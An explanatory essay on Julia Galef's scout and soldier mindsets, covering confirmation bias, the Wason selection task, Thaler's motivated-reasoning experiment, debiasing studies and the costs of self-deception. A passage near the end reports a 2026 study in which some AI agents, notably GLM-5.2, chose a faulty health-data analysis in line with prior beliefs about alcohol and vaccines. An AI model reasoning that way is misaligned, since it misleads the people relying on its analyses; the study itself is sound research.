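# Scout mindset and soldier mindset: Julia Galef's account of confirmation bias

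## What Galef means by soldier and scout

The American writer and podcaster Julia Galef uses the terms "soldier mindset" and "scout mindset" for two aims a person may have when thinking. Someone in soldier mindset uses reasoning to defend a belief they hold or would like to hold. Someone in scout mindset is trying to find out what is true, even if the answer is unwelcome. Galef introduced the pair in a 2016 TED talk and developed it in *The Scout Mindset*, which Penguin Random House (2021) published on 13 April 2021. Psychologists had already studied soldier mindset for decades as motivated reasoning, and Galef does not present it as a discovery. Her book is mostly about scout mindset.

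### From listing biases to asking about motives

Galef studied statistics at Columbia University, worked as a freelance journalist and in 2010 started the podcast *Rationally Speaking* with Massimo Pigliucci, according to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*. Two years later she moved from New York to Berkeley to help found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). *58 minutes with … Julia Galef* (Wallace, 2021) names her co-founders as the mathematician Anna Salamon, the research scientist Andrew Critch and the educator Michael Smith. The nonprofit ran workshops that helped people apply principles from cognitive science, with some economics and philosophy, to decisions about their careers and lives.

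Galef first thought that teaching people about cognitive biases and logical fallacies would make them reason better. By the time her book came out, she called that view naive. She told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that people who had learned about biases and fallacies went onto internet forums and accused their opponents of bias, but never looked for it in themselves (Greenberg (2021), in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)*). She still thought people needed to know how to reason, but she now thought the limiting factor was whether they wanted to use that knowledge to find things out or to protect what they already believed. She offers this as a practitioner's impression, formed over several years of workshops.

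### Three questions

Galef distinguishes the mindsets by the question a person asks about a claim, usually without noticing. In soldier mindset, people ask "Can I believe it?" about a claim they want to be true and "Must I believe it?" about one they dislike. They look for an excuse to accept the first or reject the second, and one passable argument or objection is enough. A football fan does this with the referee's calls, and a supporter of capital punishment may do it with a study of whether executions deter crime. In scout mindset, people ask "Is it true?" about both kinds of claim. According to Rob Bensinger's chapter summary, *Outline of Galef’s “Scout Mindset”*, the book's technical names for soldier and scout mindset are directionally motivated reasoning and accuracy motivated reasoning.

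The soldier image comes from ordinary speech, in which people buttress a position, shoot down an argument or concede a point. A scout draws a map, and may hope for a bridge across the river but does not draw one where there is none. In *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, the physicist Sean Carroll objected that an army of scouts would lose, since somebody has to stop deliberating and fight. Galef granted that the metaphor is imperfect. She had considered using a judge and a lawyer instead, but dropped them because a judge only weighs what others bring in. She answered Carroll that both terms refer only to how people decide what to believe. An entrepreneur, for example, can pursue a plan single-mindedly for a quarter and then reassess it when the sales figures arrive.

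### The Dreyfus affair

Galef's main illustration is the Dreyfus affair in France. In 1894, officers of the general staff pieced together a torn-up memo and learned that someone in their ranks was selling military secrets to Germany. They soon concluded that it was Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish officer of his rank in a deeply antisemitic army, although he had a clean record and they could find no motive.

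TED's *Why you think you’re right, even when you’re wrong* (2017), the essay Galef adapted from her talk, describes the officers' reasoning. They compared Dreyfus's handwriting with the memo and saw a match, though outside experts were much less sure. The officers searched his apartment, found no sign of espionage, and concluded that he had hidden the evidence. His former teachers recalled that he had studied foreign languages, which the officers took as a sign of an early wish to conspire with foreign governments. They also found his good memory suspicious, because a spy has a lot to remember. The court found him guilty and sent him to Devil's Island for life.

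The example depends on the officers having been sincere. Galef writes that historians do not think they framed Dreyfus, and as far as anyone can tell, they believed the case was strong. Planting evidence would have been lying, which is a different failing from soldier mindset. People in soldier mindset are unaware of it and feel that they are following the facts.

Galef's example of a scout is Colonel Georges Picquart, who at first was as sure of Dreyfus's guilt as everyone else and shared much of his colleagues' antisemitism. According to a reader's *Book Review* on the forum The Motte, the army had put him in a counterespionage post and asked him to gather more evidence against Dreyfus, in case anyone questioned the conviction. He found that the spying had continued after Dreyfus went to prison, and that another officer's handwriting matched the memo perfectly. He took ten years to clear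 Dreyfus and spent part of that time in prison for disloyalty. Galef thinks Picquart's prejudice makes him a better example, because he had the same reasons to be biased as the others, but his wish to find the truth was stronger. The story is weak evidence, because Galef chose it knowing who had been right, and because historians can document what Picquart did more easily than what he wanted.

### Nobody is purely one or the other

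Galef thinks everyone is part soldier and part scout, in a mix that varies with the day and the topic. Even scientists "will always be part soldier", she says in the Noahpinion interview *Julia Galef*. A person looking up the address of an appointment has every reason to want the right answer. In politics the incentives favor soldier mindset, because a voter gains almost nothing from a true belief about tariffs but wins friends' approval by sharing their belief. Whether to leave a partner is a mixed case, because the answer matters a great deal but one possible answer is painful to act on.

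Feeling objective does not make someone a scout either. Galef's example is the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who defended his friend Jeffrey Epstein by saying that as a scientist he judged on empirical evidence. In her view, he simply trusted his friend over the women who accused him, and his appeal to science made that trust look like a conclusion drawn from evidence.

Intelligence does not protect people from motivated reasoning either. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School surveyed Americans on climate change and scored their scientific knowledge and reasoning. Among the lowest scorers, about a third of both liberals and conservatives accepted that humans are warming the planet. Among the highest, nearly all liberals did, but only about 20% of conservatives. Galef told Carroll that she doubts the common conclusion that clever people are better at deceiving themselves, because high scorers may just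 care more about politics and know better what their side is supposed to think. She claims only that knowledge does not protect anyone from motivated reasoning. Her caution has held up well. The LessWrong essay *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports that findings that expertise makes bias worse have failed to replicate, and that expertise does not usually reduce bias.

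### Confirmation bias with nothing at stake

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes, whatever the cause. One cause is motivated reasoning, in which a mostly unconscious wish for a conclusion biases the reasoning towards it. Readers often treat the two as the same. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the book as a work on confirmation bias, the one bias that he said is "destroying civilization". Galef is more careful, and told Carroll that soldier mindset covers rationalizing, wishful thinking, denial and, only "to some extent", confirmation bias.

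A puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968 shows why the qualifier is needed. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces include a D, a 3 and a 7. The experimenter states the rule that if there is a D on one side of a card, there is a 3 on the other. To learn whether the rule holds for these four cards, one must turn over the D and the 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Turning over the 3 could reveal a case that fits the rule but could not test it, because no letter on its back would break the rule.

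Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by whether the rule was abstract, like the one above, about everyday matters such as destinations and modes of transport, or "deontic", meaning about what people may do. The percentages are shares of the four selections that the early studies had recorded, and the cards are named as in Wason's version.

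| Kind of rule | D alone | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract (104 experiments) | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday (44) | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Deontic (80) | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

With an abstract rule, three quarters of these selections left out the 7, and 44% included the uninformative 3. No participant had any reason to hope that D's go with 3's. They had met the rule a minute earlier, and the experimenter had in effect asked them the scout's question, "Is it true?" A person can want only the truth here and still fail to turn over the 7. Performance improves when the rule has different content. Most participants check the right cards when asked to catch people who break the rule that beer drinkers must be over 19. A difference in what they wanted to believe seems unlikely to explain that improvement.

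Ragni and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of insight. In *50 years of the selection task*, Khemlani (2018) summarizes the journal version of their account, in which intuition picks the cards that match the rule and only deliberation looks for counterexamples. Psychologists still argue about this. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task, including Oaksford and Chater's, which defends the usual choices as a reasonable way to gather evidence when the things a rule mentions are rare. The news item *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) records a further exchange with two critics, Kellen and Klauer, about the meta-analysis. None of the proposed explanations involves wanting a particular answer to be true.

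The LessWrong essay lists other sources of confirmation bias that need no motive: people start from different beliefs, discount what comes from the opposing camp, and assume that new facts will fit with old ones. Motivated reasoning can also work against an existing belief. A patient who believes a lump is malignant but hopes it is not may reason like a soldier against their own belief. Such cases are rare. People usually want to believe what they already believe, so in practice an observer cannot tell whether the desire or the existing belief is biasing their reasoning.

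### Scouts and actively open-minded thinkers

Galef's scout is close to an older concept in psychology, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls actively open-minded thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire about how people ought to think. *Cognitive styles and psi* quotes two of the items: "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", where agreement lowers the respondent's score, and one that calls willingness to be convinced by opposing arguments a sign of good character. Galef's TED essay describes scouts in nearly the same terms, as people who think it virtuous to test their beliefs and are less likely to see weakness in someone who changes her mind. She adds that researchers have found that these traits predict good judgment.

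That is right for many biases, but it seems to be wrong for the one that matters most here, myside bias, which is the tendency to weigh and produce arguments in favour of one's own side. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that people who score high on this kind of thinking avoid most cognitive biases better, but that the scores have failed to predict myside bias. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* describes two further studies with the same result and mentions a possible explanation, which is that the disposition may help only when beliefs are weakly held.

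Galef could reply that Baron's scale, as she told Carroll, measures what people think good thinking is, not what they do. She writes in the book that "the only real sign of a scout is whether you act like one". By that definition, a questionnaire about ideals was always likely to miss the scouts. But if the scores do not identify scouts, the research showing that high scorers judge well is no longer evidence that scouts do.

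### Separating the wish from the prior

Carroll raised his own refusal to examine a space drive as a possible case of soldier mindset. Enthusiasts press him to look at the drive, which would run without propellant and so violate the conservation of momentum. Galef answered by distinguishing between dismissing a claim because one's background beliefs make it very improbable and dismissing it because one does not want it to be true, although the two look alike from outside.

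In probability theory, a *prior* is how probable a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. *Bayesian updating* means changing that probability by as much as the evidence warrants. To do this, one multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The officers who searched Dreyfus's apartment broke this rule. Finding incriminating papers would have raised the odds of his guilt, so finding none should have lowered them, at least a little.

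The economist Michael Thaler adds the wish as a separate term. In logarithms, where multiplying odds becomes adding, the model in Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, reads:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The motive is how much more the person wants the claim to be true than false. Its weight is φ, which Thaler calls susceptibility. If φ = 0, the last term vanishes and the person is a Bayesian, however strong their hopes. If φ > 0, they reason as if they had received an extra piece of evidence.

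Someone who gives a claim a 50% probability has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Worthless evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so a Bayesian who sees it stays at 50%. For a motivated reasoner whose φ × motive equals ln 2, the odds double to 2 to 1 and belief rises to 67%. If the evidence instead counts two to one against the claim, a Bayesian drops to 33%, while the motivated reasoner's evidence and motive terms cancel, so they stay at 50% and appear to have ignored the evidence. Carroll's refusal, if he describes himself correctly, comes entirely from the first term on the right-hand side.

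Earlier experiments had trouble detecting the last term. They typically gave people partly informative good or bad news and checked whether the good news changed their beliefs more. Of eight such studies that Thaler cites, three found this asymmetry and five did not. People underreact to evidence of every kind, and this larger error hides the asymmetry. To avoid this problem, Thaler sent people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing.

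In June 2018 he recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks; 987 of them passed his attention checks. They answered factual questions with numerical answers, nine of them on politically charged topics. One question asked for the US murder and manslaughter rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that the 2008 rate was 54 per million people. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message that the answer was greater, or less, than their guess. It came from one of two sources picked at random: True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants rated the chance that it came from True News, and accurate answers improved their odds of a $10 bonus.

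Because each guess is a median, the prior doesn't affect the result. Suppose a Republican guesses 70 and a Democrat 45. Their beliefs about crime differ widely, but each has said that the truth is as likely to be above their own guess as below it. For each of them, then, the message "greater than your guess" is as likely to come from True News as from Fake News. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message tells them nothing about its source. Neither stubbornness about the prior nor a general slowness to update can make them trust one message more than the other. If the Republican still trusts "greater" more than "less", only the motive term can explain the difference.

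Participants rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not, with a standard error of 0.6. The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. People also trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News on the political topics, because false messages pushed them further in the direction they had already erred. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

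The effect is real and moderate. Ratings averaged about 57%, and near that level a 9-point gap means the odds are roughly one and a half times as high for the welcome message as for the unwelcome one. In the worked example, where the two messages would lead to 67% and 33%, the odds differ by a factor of four.

Thaler tested several rival explanations, including that participants were cheering for their party without believing what they reported. But those who could revise their first guess were also more likely to follow a welcome message than an unwelcome one, which a Bayesian who was only cheering would have no reason to do. It is harder to rule out that people guess hastily at first, then think again when they see the second screen and arrive at an answer closer to their party's. Thaler notes that they spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds),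 which is some evidence against this explanation, but time is a crude measure of thought.

The experiment can measure only the product of φ, how readily people bend their reasoning, and the motive, how much they want a particular answer. Strong partisans may bend their reasoning more readily than moderates, or they may do so just as readily but want their side's answer more. As a remedy, Galef proposes changing how people feel about being wrong, so that a mistake brings curiosity or even pride instead of shame. In Thaler's terms, that would weaken the motive without changing φ.

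## The self-tests and what they can detect

To correct for soldier mindset, people first have to notice that they are in it. Galef thinks they cannot do this by checking whether their reasoning makes sense, because it usually does. The officers who convicted Dreyfus could have reviewed their case and found each step acceptable. But they never saw how they would have interpreted the same handwriting, or the same fruitless search, if they had liked the suspect.

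Galef compares this to a trick that magicians call forcing. The magician wants the spectator to end up with the left of two cards, and asks them to point to one. If they point to the left card, he says it is theirs. If they point to the right card, he says he will take it away. The spectator gets the left card either way, but hears only one of the two responses and feels they chose freely. A Democratic voter who forgives a Democratic senator is in a similar position, because the voter doesn't also have to judge a Republican senator who did the same thing.

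Galef's remedy is to imagine changing one feature of the question that ought not to matter, such as the senator's party, and see whether one's judgment changes too. According to *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, she warns readers that putting the question into words is not enough and that they have to imagine themselves in the other situation. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023) gives the example of a child who has just hit another child and, when asked if he would mind being hit the same way, says he'd be fine with it, probably without having imagined it.

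### Five tests and a bet

In the double standard test, people ask whether they are judging one person or group by a standard they would not apply to another. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* repeats Galef's example of a Democrat whose party planned to abolish the filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority of senators block a vote. He imagined George W. Bush using a similar tactic to pass a war budget, and realized that he "wouldn't like it one bit". Galef told the podcast World of DaaS that she has often failed this test. She would be excusing something a politician on her side had done, and then notice that she would have demanded that an opponent be punished for it.

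Failing a self-test does not always reveal a bias. Galef also uses the example of a voter who forgives adultery more easily in a Democrat than in a Republican. *Book Review* objects that the voter may care about hypocrisy and may reasonably be harsher on a politician who campaigned on family values, in which case the two politicians differ in more than their party.

In the outsider test, a person imagines someone else stepping into their situation and asks what that newcomer would do. Galef's example is Intel, which had built its business on memory chips and by the mid-1980s was losing that market to Japanese companies. Andy Grove, the company's president, asked its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the new chief executive would get out of memory chips. They decided to do it themselves, and Intel turned to microprocessors.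 According to Econlib's *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, the test is valuable because it relieves people of the baggage of their own past actions, which a newcomer would not carry.

The conformity test checks whether someone would still hold a view if the other people who share it dropped it. Barack Obama tried a version of this on his advisers when he was president. If someone agreed with him, he would pretend to have changed his mind and ask them to explain why they believed what they had just said. His version is more reliable than Galef's because the adviser faced a president who seemed to disagree, instead of having to imagine one. But an adviser who wavered was not necessarily a yes-man, because a well-informed president's opinion is evidence, and losing it is a reason to be somewhat less sure.

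In the selective skeptic test, one asks how credible a piece of evidence would seem if it supported the other side. Internet Infidels' reviewer considers this a variation on the double standard test, with studies in place of politicians. Galef's example comes from her research for the book, when she came across a study claiming that soldier mindset makes people successful, checked its methods and found plenty of flaws. She then imagined that the study had reached the opposite conclusion, and realized she would have looked for a place to put it in the book. She went back over the studies she had been planning to cite and, according to Quillette, left most of them out.

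In the status quo bias test, a person imagines that their current situation is not the status quo and considers whether they would choose it. Someone hesitating over a job offer, for example, imagines already having the new job and considers whether they would switch back. Scott Alexander applied the test to inches and miles because he sometimes feels tempted to defend them. He thinks that if America already used the metric system, everybody would find a proposal to adopt inches and miles crazy. He adds that the cost of switching can be a good reason to leave things as they are. A person who would stay put in either situation therefore fails the test, but may have a good reason for staying.

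Galef has a separate exercise, the equivalent bet test, for estimating how sure a person is of a prediction. It draws on the evolutionary psychologist Robert Kurzban's comparison of the mind to a company in which a press secretary makes claims and a board of directors makes bets. The person consults the board by choosing between two bets. For the prediction that self-driving cars will be on the market within a year, one bet pays $100 if that happens, and the other pays $100 for drawing the only grey ball from a bag that also holds three orange ones. Someone who prefers the draw gives the prediction less than a 25% chance. With seven orange balls in the bag, the chance of drawing the grey one is 12.5%, and someone who now prefers to bet on the cars gives the prediction a higher chance than that. Changing the number of balls further narrows the range.

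The bet measures how confident a person is, but not where the confidence came from. Thaler's participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, yet they still put more trust in news that suited their party.

### Experiments on considering the opposite

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in effect ran the selective skeptic test on other people. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the experiment in detail. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the researchers picked 24 firm supporters of capital punishment and 24 firm opponents. Every participant read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The studies used different methods, such as a comparison of neighboring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Participants read each result first, then a description of the method with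 criticisms of it. They rated the studies on scales from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online in 2014. The table shows how much higher each group rated the study that found deterrence than the one that did not.

| Rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted | 3.1 | −1.8 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
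| How convincing | 3.2 | −2.2 | 4.1 | −2.2 |

Both groups rated the study that supported their view more highly, in 1979 and again 35 years later. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it is about as well established as any finding in this field.

The 1979 experiment is better known for a second claim, that people who read mixed evidence become more extreme in their views. After reading both studies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. Edwards (1996) calls this polarization a logical consequence of the lopsided ratings. But it seems to depend on asking people how much their views have changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in self-reported changes of attitude on capital punishment, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that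 measured attitudes before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens, but infrequently.

Guess and Coppock mainly criticize the 1979 experiment for having no control group. All 48 students read the same mixture of supporting and opposing evidence, so nobody could tell what effect either kind had. When they gave randomly chosen groups different amounts of each, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. People can think poorly of an unwelcome study and still shift their views toward its findings.

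*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested whether people rate studies more evenly when they check themselves for bias. One group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the study had come out the other way, which is essentially Galef's selective skeptic test. Another group had instructions to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than these instructions did. A second experiment, on how people check their impressions of someone's personality, found the same. In both experiments, materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also helped. The two experiments had 150 participants in total. The comparison supports Galef's point that intending to be objective does little, since people who already feel objective see nothing to correct.

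Later results are less encouraging. In *‘Consider the Opposite’*, van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) taught the strategy to university students in a preregistered study, meaning they had committed to their analysis in advance. They divided 132 students into five groups. One received no training, one only watched an instructional video, and three watched the video and practiced, two of them with feedback on their answers. Students who got feedback did better on problems involving confirmation bias than students who did not, whether the feedback explained the solution or just gave the correct answer. No group did better than the others on problems involving other biases. The study was small and its pre-test unreliable, but it suggests that reading about the technique in a book may not be enough.

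*Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested whether considering the opposite, teaching people about bias, or telling them about social norms would reduce confirmation bias. Telling people about social norms made them less inclined to choose information that suited their views, but there was little evidence that the other two did. None of the three significantly reduced biased assimilation, which considering the opposite had reduced in 1984. The 2023 study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the results were in, so a disappointing result was no harder to publish. That is a reason to trust it over the older experiments, although a non-significant result does not prove that a technique is useless.

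*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) provides the best evidence that training can work outside the laboratory. In the study, 290 graduate students took a single training session against confirmation bias, some before and some after solving a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was related to the training. Those who had already taken the training were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their initial hypothesis. The training differs from Galef's tests, but the result answers the worry that people reason better only while someone is reminding them to. Readers of her book have a harder task, because they must decide to run the test on a belief they would rather leave alone.

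### How a fair judge can fail

A more basic problem with the selective skeptic test is that a person with no stake in the answer can fail it. Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true. She reads the methods of a new study on it and gives the study a 70% chance of being sound. Sound studies get the right answer 95% of the time, and flawed ones 50% of the time.

A sound study will support the claim if the claim is true and the study is right (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855), or if the claim is false and the study is wrong (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). That makes 86% in all, against 50% for a flawed study. If the result does support the claim, the probability that the study is sound becomes

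(0.7 × 0.86) / (0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 80%.

If the result goes against the claim, 0.14 replaces 0.86 and the probability drops to about 40%. The judge would therefore trust the same study half as much if it had come out the other way. She fails the test even though her wishes play no part in the calculation. The table repeats the calculation for two other priors.

| Prior for the claim | Study sound, if it supports the claim | Study sound, if it opposes the claim | Claim true, after support | Claim true, after opposition |
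|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% | 98% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 82% | 19% | 99.98% | 99.6% |

The gap disappears when the prior is 50%, so the test works best on questions where a person has a strong preference and little background knowledge.

Alexander's example belongs in the bottom row. He asks readers to imagine that an eminent psychologist has pooled the results of ninety careful experiments on telepathy and found that it does not exist. Most people would consider the matter settled. A real meta-analysis fitting this description found that telepathy does exist, and most people assume something must be wrong with it. Alexander thinks they are entitled to assume this, just as he would believe a friend who said he saw a coyote in the California hills but doubt one who said he saw a polar bear. By the same reasoning, though, a believer in telepathy is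 entitled to doubt a meta-analysis that finds no evidence of it.

Galef can accept much of this. She says that thought experiments cannot tell anyone what is true, and she discussed with Carroll a mistake that no prior belief can excuse, which the officers who searched Dreyfus's apartment also made. Her example was Earl Warren, the California politician who wanted to intern Japanese Americans during the Second World War. When someone pointed out that there had been no sign of sabotage, he took this as further confirmation that they were planning it in secret. The judge who rated the studies does not make this mistake. Whatever her prior, a supporting result multiplies the odds on the claim by 4.4 and an opposing one divides them by 4.4. If she read one study of each kind, she would end up where she began, however unequally she rated them. Edwards's inference from unequal ratings to polarization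 is therefore invalid, and Guess and Coppock's participants, who rated the studies unequally but changed their views in the direction of the evidence, may have been more reasonable than they looked.

A prior also doesn't justify overlooking a particular flaw. It affects how likely a study is to be flawed, but a flaw such as a missing control group is there whatever the study found. Galef had found real flaws in the study she disliked, and they would have been there even if it had agreed with her. She was right to recheck her other studies, even if she had good reason to expect them to be correct.

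Many cases remain in which a prior and a wish lead to the same conclusion. The conclusion alone often cannot show which of the two produced it, a difficulty for which Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, cites Andrew Little's 2025 article *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating*. Yang proposes looking at the steps that led to the conclusion. Someone defending a conclusion will keep searching when a result is unwelcome and stop when it suits them, and their view of which method is correct will depend on the result it gives.

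In August 2026 Yang reported an experiment that looked for these signs in four AI agents. The agents analyzed identical synthetic health records, which described people exposed to alcohol in some runs and to a COVID-19 vaccine in others, and had to decide whether the exposure caused throat cancer. The data contained a real harmful effect. Three of the four agents consistently found it for alcohol but not for the vaccine, in line with beliefs Yang had measured beforehand. Agents could miss the effect by adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure. GLM-5.2 preferred this faulty analysis in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. Yang then used data with no real effect, where the same analysis produced a false one. GLM-5.2 now preferred that analysis in 20% of alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. A belief about what causes cancer would not explain this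 reversal. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, never preferred the faulty analysis. Yang sees suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, but measured only what the agents believed, not what they wanted, so "confirmation bias" is the safer term. Yang does not draw the parallel with Galef's tests, but separate runs allow researchers to observe the kind of comparison that a person taking those tests can only imagine.

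People can judge a study's methods before they look at the result. Once they know the result, they cannot forget it and reread the study with the opposite one. Galef recommends a similar step, deciding in advance what will count as success or failure, which she considers a sign of a scout. The judge who wrote down 70% beforehand may still move to 80% or 40% once she knows the result, but she can work out how much of the change her prior accounts for. A drop to 10% would need further explanation.

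## Whether self-deception costs more than it brings

Galef accepts that a false belief can be useful, so people who catch themselves in soldier mindset still need a reason to give it up. She argues that people get less out of deceiving themselves than they think, and that they can usually get the same thing honestly. She claims that people would gain from being somewhat more truth-seeking than they are by default, but not that everyone is always better off knowing the truth. She told Carroll that she had never heard an adequate defense of that stronger claim.

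### Six uses for a false belief

According to *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, the book lists three emotional purposes that soldier mindset serves (comfort, self-esteem and morale) and three social ones (persuasion, image and belonging).

| End | A belief that might serve it | What Galef recommends instead |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | "It wasn't my fault" | Make a plan, or look for a thought that is both true and consoling |
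| Self-esteem | "Foreign languages don't matter," from someone who is bad at them | The same ways of coping |
| Morale | "My company is certain to succeed" | Treat the company as a bet worth taking |
| Persuasion | "My side is in the right," from a lawyer | Be self-assured, and honest about uncertainty |
| Image | Whatever opinion looks sophisticated | The same self-assurance |
| Belonging | Whatever one's friends think | Hold group identities lightly and choose friends who value the truth |

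A gloomy belief can serve these ends too. Someone who decides that a situation is hopeless no longer has to worry about it.

If people deceived themselves only when it benefited them, they would not need Galef's advice. The economist Bryan Caplan calls such people "rationally irrational", using "rational" in two senses. Epistemic rationality means forming accurate beliefs, and instrumental rationality means acting in ways that achieve one's goals. Rationally irrational people give up only as much accuracy as their goals require. They have to do this unconsciously, because people find it hard to believe something they know they chose for its benefits. In Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), her interview with Greenberg, Galef calls this idea one of the best objections to her thesis. If it were right, she says, she couldn't promise readers that they would be better off as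 scouts.

### Why people misjudge the trade

Galef argues that people make this trade badly, for four reasons. The first is that they give too much weight to immediate rewards, which is also why they break diets and put off work. Denying a mistake feels better right away, while the benefit of admitting it, a lower chance of repeating it, comes later. Suppose denial spares someone 10 units of embarrassment today but causes them 15 units of harm next year. If they count next year's harm at half its size, it seems like only 7.5 units, so denial looks worthwhile.

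People also overlook the knock-on effects of a false belief. Galef's example is a man who deceives himself into thinking he is very attractive. He then has to explain why women don't want to date him, and concludes that women are shallow. When other people tell him they aren't, he has to explain that too, and may decide that everyone is lying to him about how the world works. He could hardly have foreseen this when he first deceived himself.

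People also underestimate how much self-deception weakens good habits. Admitting an error about politics brings a voter no direct benefit, but Galef thinks it is practice for admitting one about a business or a relationship. Finally, people overestimate the social harm of honesty, such as how badly a friend will take an apology.

The argument about habits is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of Galef's account. If, as she says, people switch between the mindsets from topic to topic, practice on one topic may not help much on another. The other three reasons are more convincing, but they show only which way people err, not by how much. Her conclusion is modest enough to allow for that.

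Galef also argues that human instincts evolved when people had little power to change their circumstances, so seeing those circumstances clearly was worth less. Today people can move, retrain or leave a group, and an accurate picture helps them choose. "More and more, it's a scout's world now," she writes in a passage that Econlib quotes. Quillette's review, *The Scout Mindset*, adds that the Magdalenian culture of the Ice Age lasted about 5,000 years, and that when life changed that slowly it made sense to copy one's elders. But copying them need not be soldier mindset. If a tradition has kept people alive for centuries, a scout would take that as evidence in its favor and give it a high prior.

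Arnold Kling, Econlib's reviewer, suggests that soldier mindset may survive because it helps groups, even where it harms their members. A society that rewards loyalty and stifles dissent might outlast one that permits anything. If Kling is right, Galef's advice could help each reader but harm a group whose members all followed it. Galef told Greenberg that she is wary of evolutionary explanations because they are hard to prove, and that her argument relies only on the fact that defending one's side feels good.

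### Comfort without illusions

Galef argues that people can meet the same needs without deceiving themselves. In *Mistakes Were Made (But Not by Me)*, the psychologists Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson write that people need some self-justification, or they would torture themselves with regret. Galef wondered why those were the only two options. She knows people who can shrug, say they could have done better and feel all right about it.

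Galef compares coping strategies to things in a bucket. Under stress, people grab the first one they touch, which is often a falsehood, but if they searched longer they could find something comforting that is also true. Someone who has lost a job can notice that they are now free to try other work, without pretending that losing it was for the best. Making a plan also helps. In a story that Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Galef spent a week telling herself that she didn't need to apologize to a friend. Then she drafted an apology in her head, just in case, and realized that her friend would appreciate it. That made apologizing seem bearable, and she could then see that she ought to do it.

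Many psychologists would say that illusions help people more than Galef does. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that unrealistically positive views of oneself are associated with good mental health. Their critics replied that people who overrate themselves set goals they cannot reach, see little reason to improve and annoy others by boasting. In her book, Galef dismisses the research linking self-deception to happiness as very poor. She told Greenberg that people who recommend self-deception often fail to distinguish it from honest coping, and give examples that involve no falsehood, such as focusing on the positives.

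The largest review of this research, *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), is harder to dismiss. It combined 299 samples totalling 126,916 participants and measured adjustment by life satisfaction, good and bad moods, and depression. People who overrated themselves more tended to report being better adjusted, with a correlation of 0.18. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56% of people who overrate themselves more than average would also be better adjusted than average, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

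Galef's complaint applies to most of the studies. Many measured narcissism or the tendency to give socially desirable answers, and people can score high on these without believing anything false. Only 25 of the 237 studies of self-reported adjustment compared people's opinions of themselves with a benchmark such as a test score. But those 25 found nearly the same correlation, 0.20.

A more serious worry is that people who exaggerate their abilities may also exaggerate their happiness. The blog Replication Index makes this point and cites one of Taylor's studies, in which positive illusions had no significant correlation with mental health as rated by peers. But the blog also calls that study underpowered, so the result is weak evidence against a link. Dufner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.12 when other people rated the participants' adjustment, and 0.25 in six studies where the raters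 were mental health experts.

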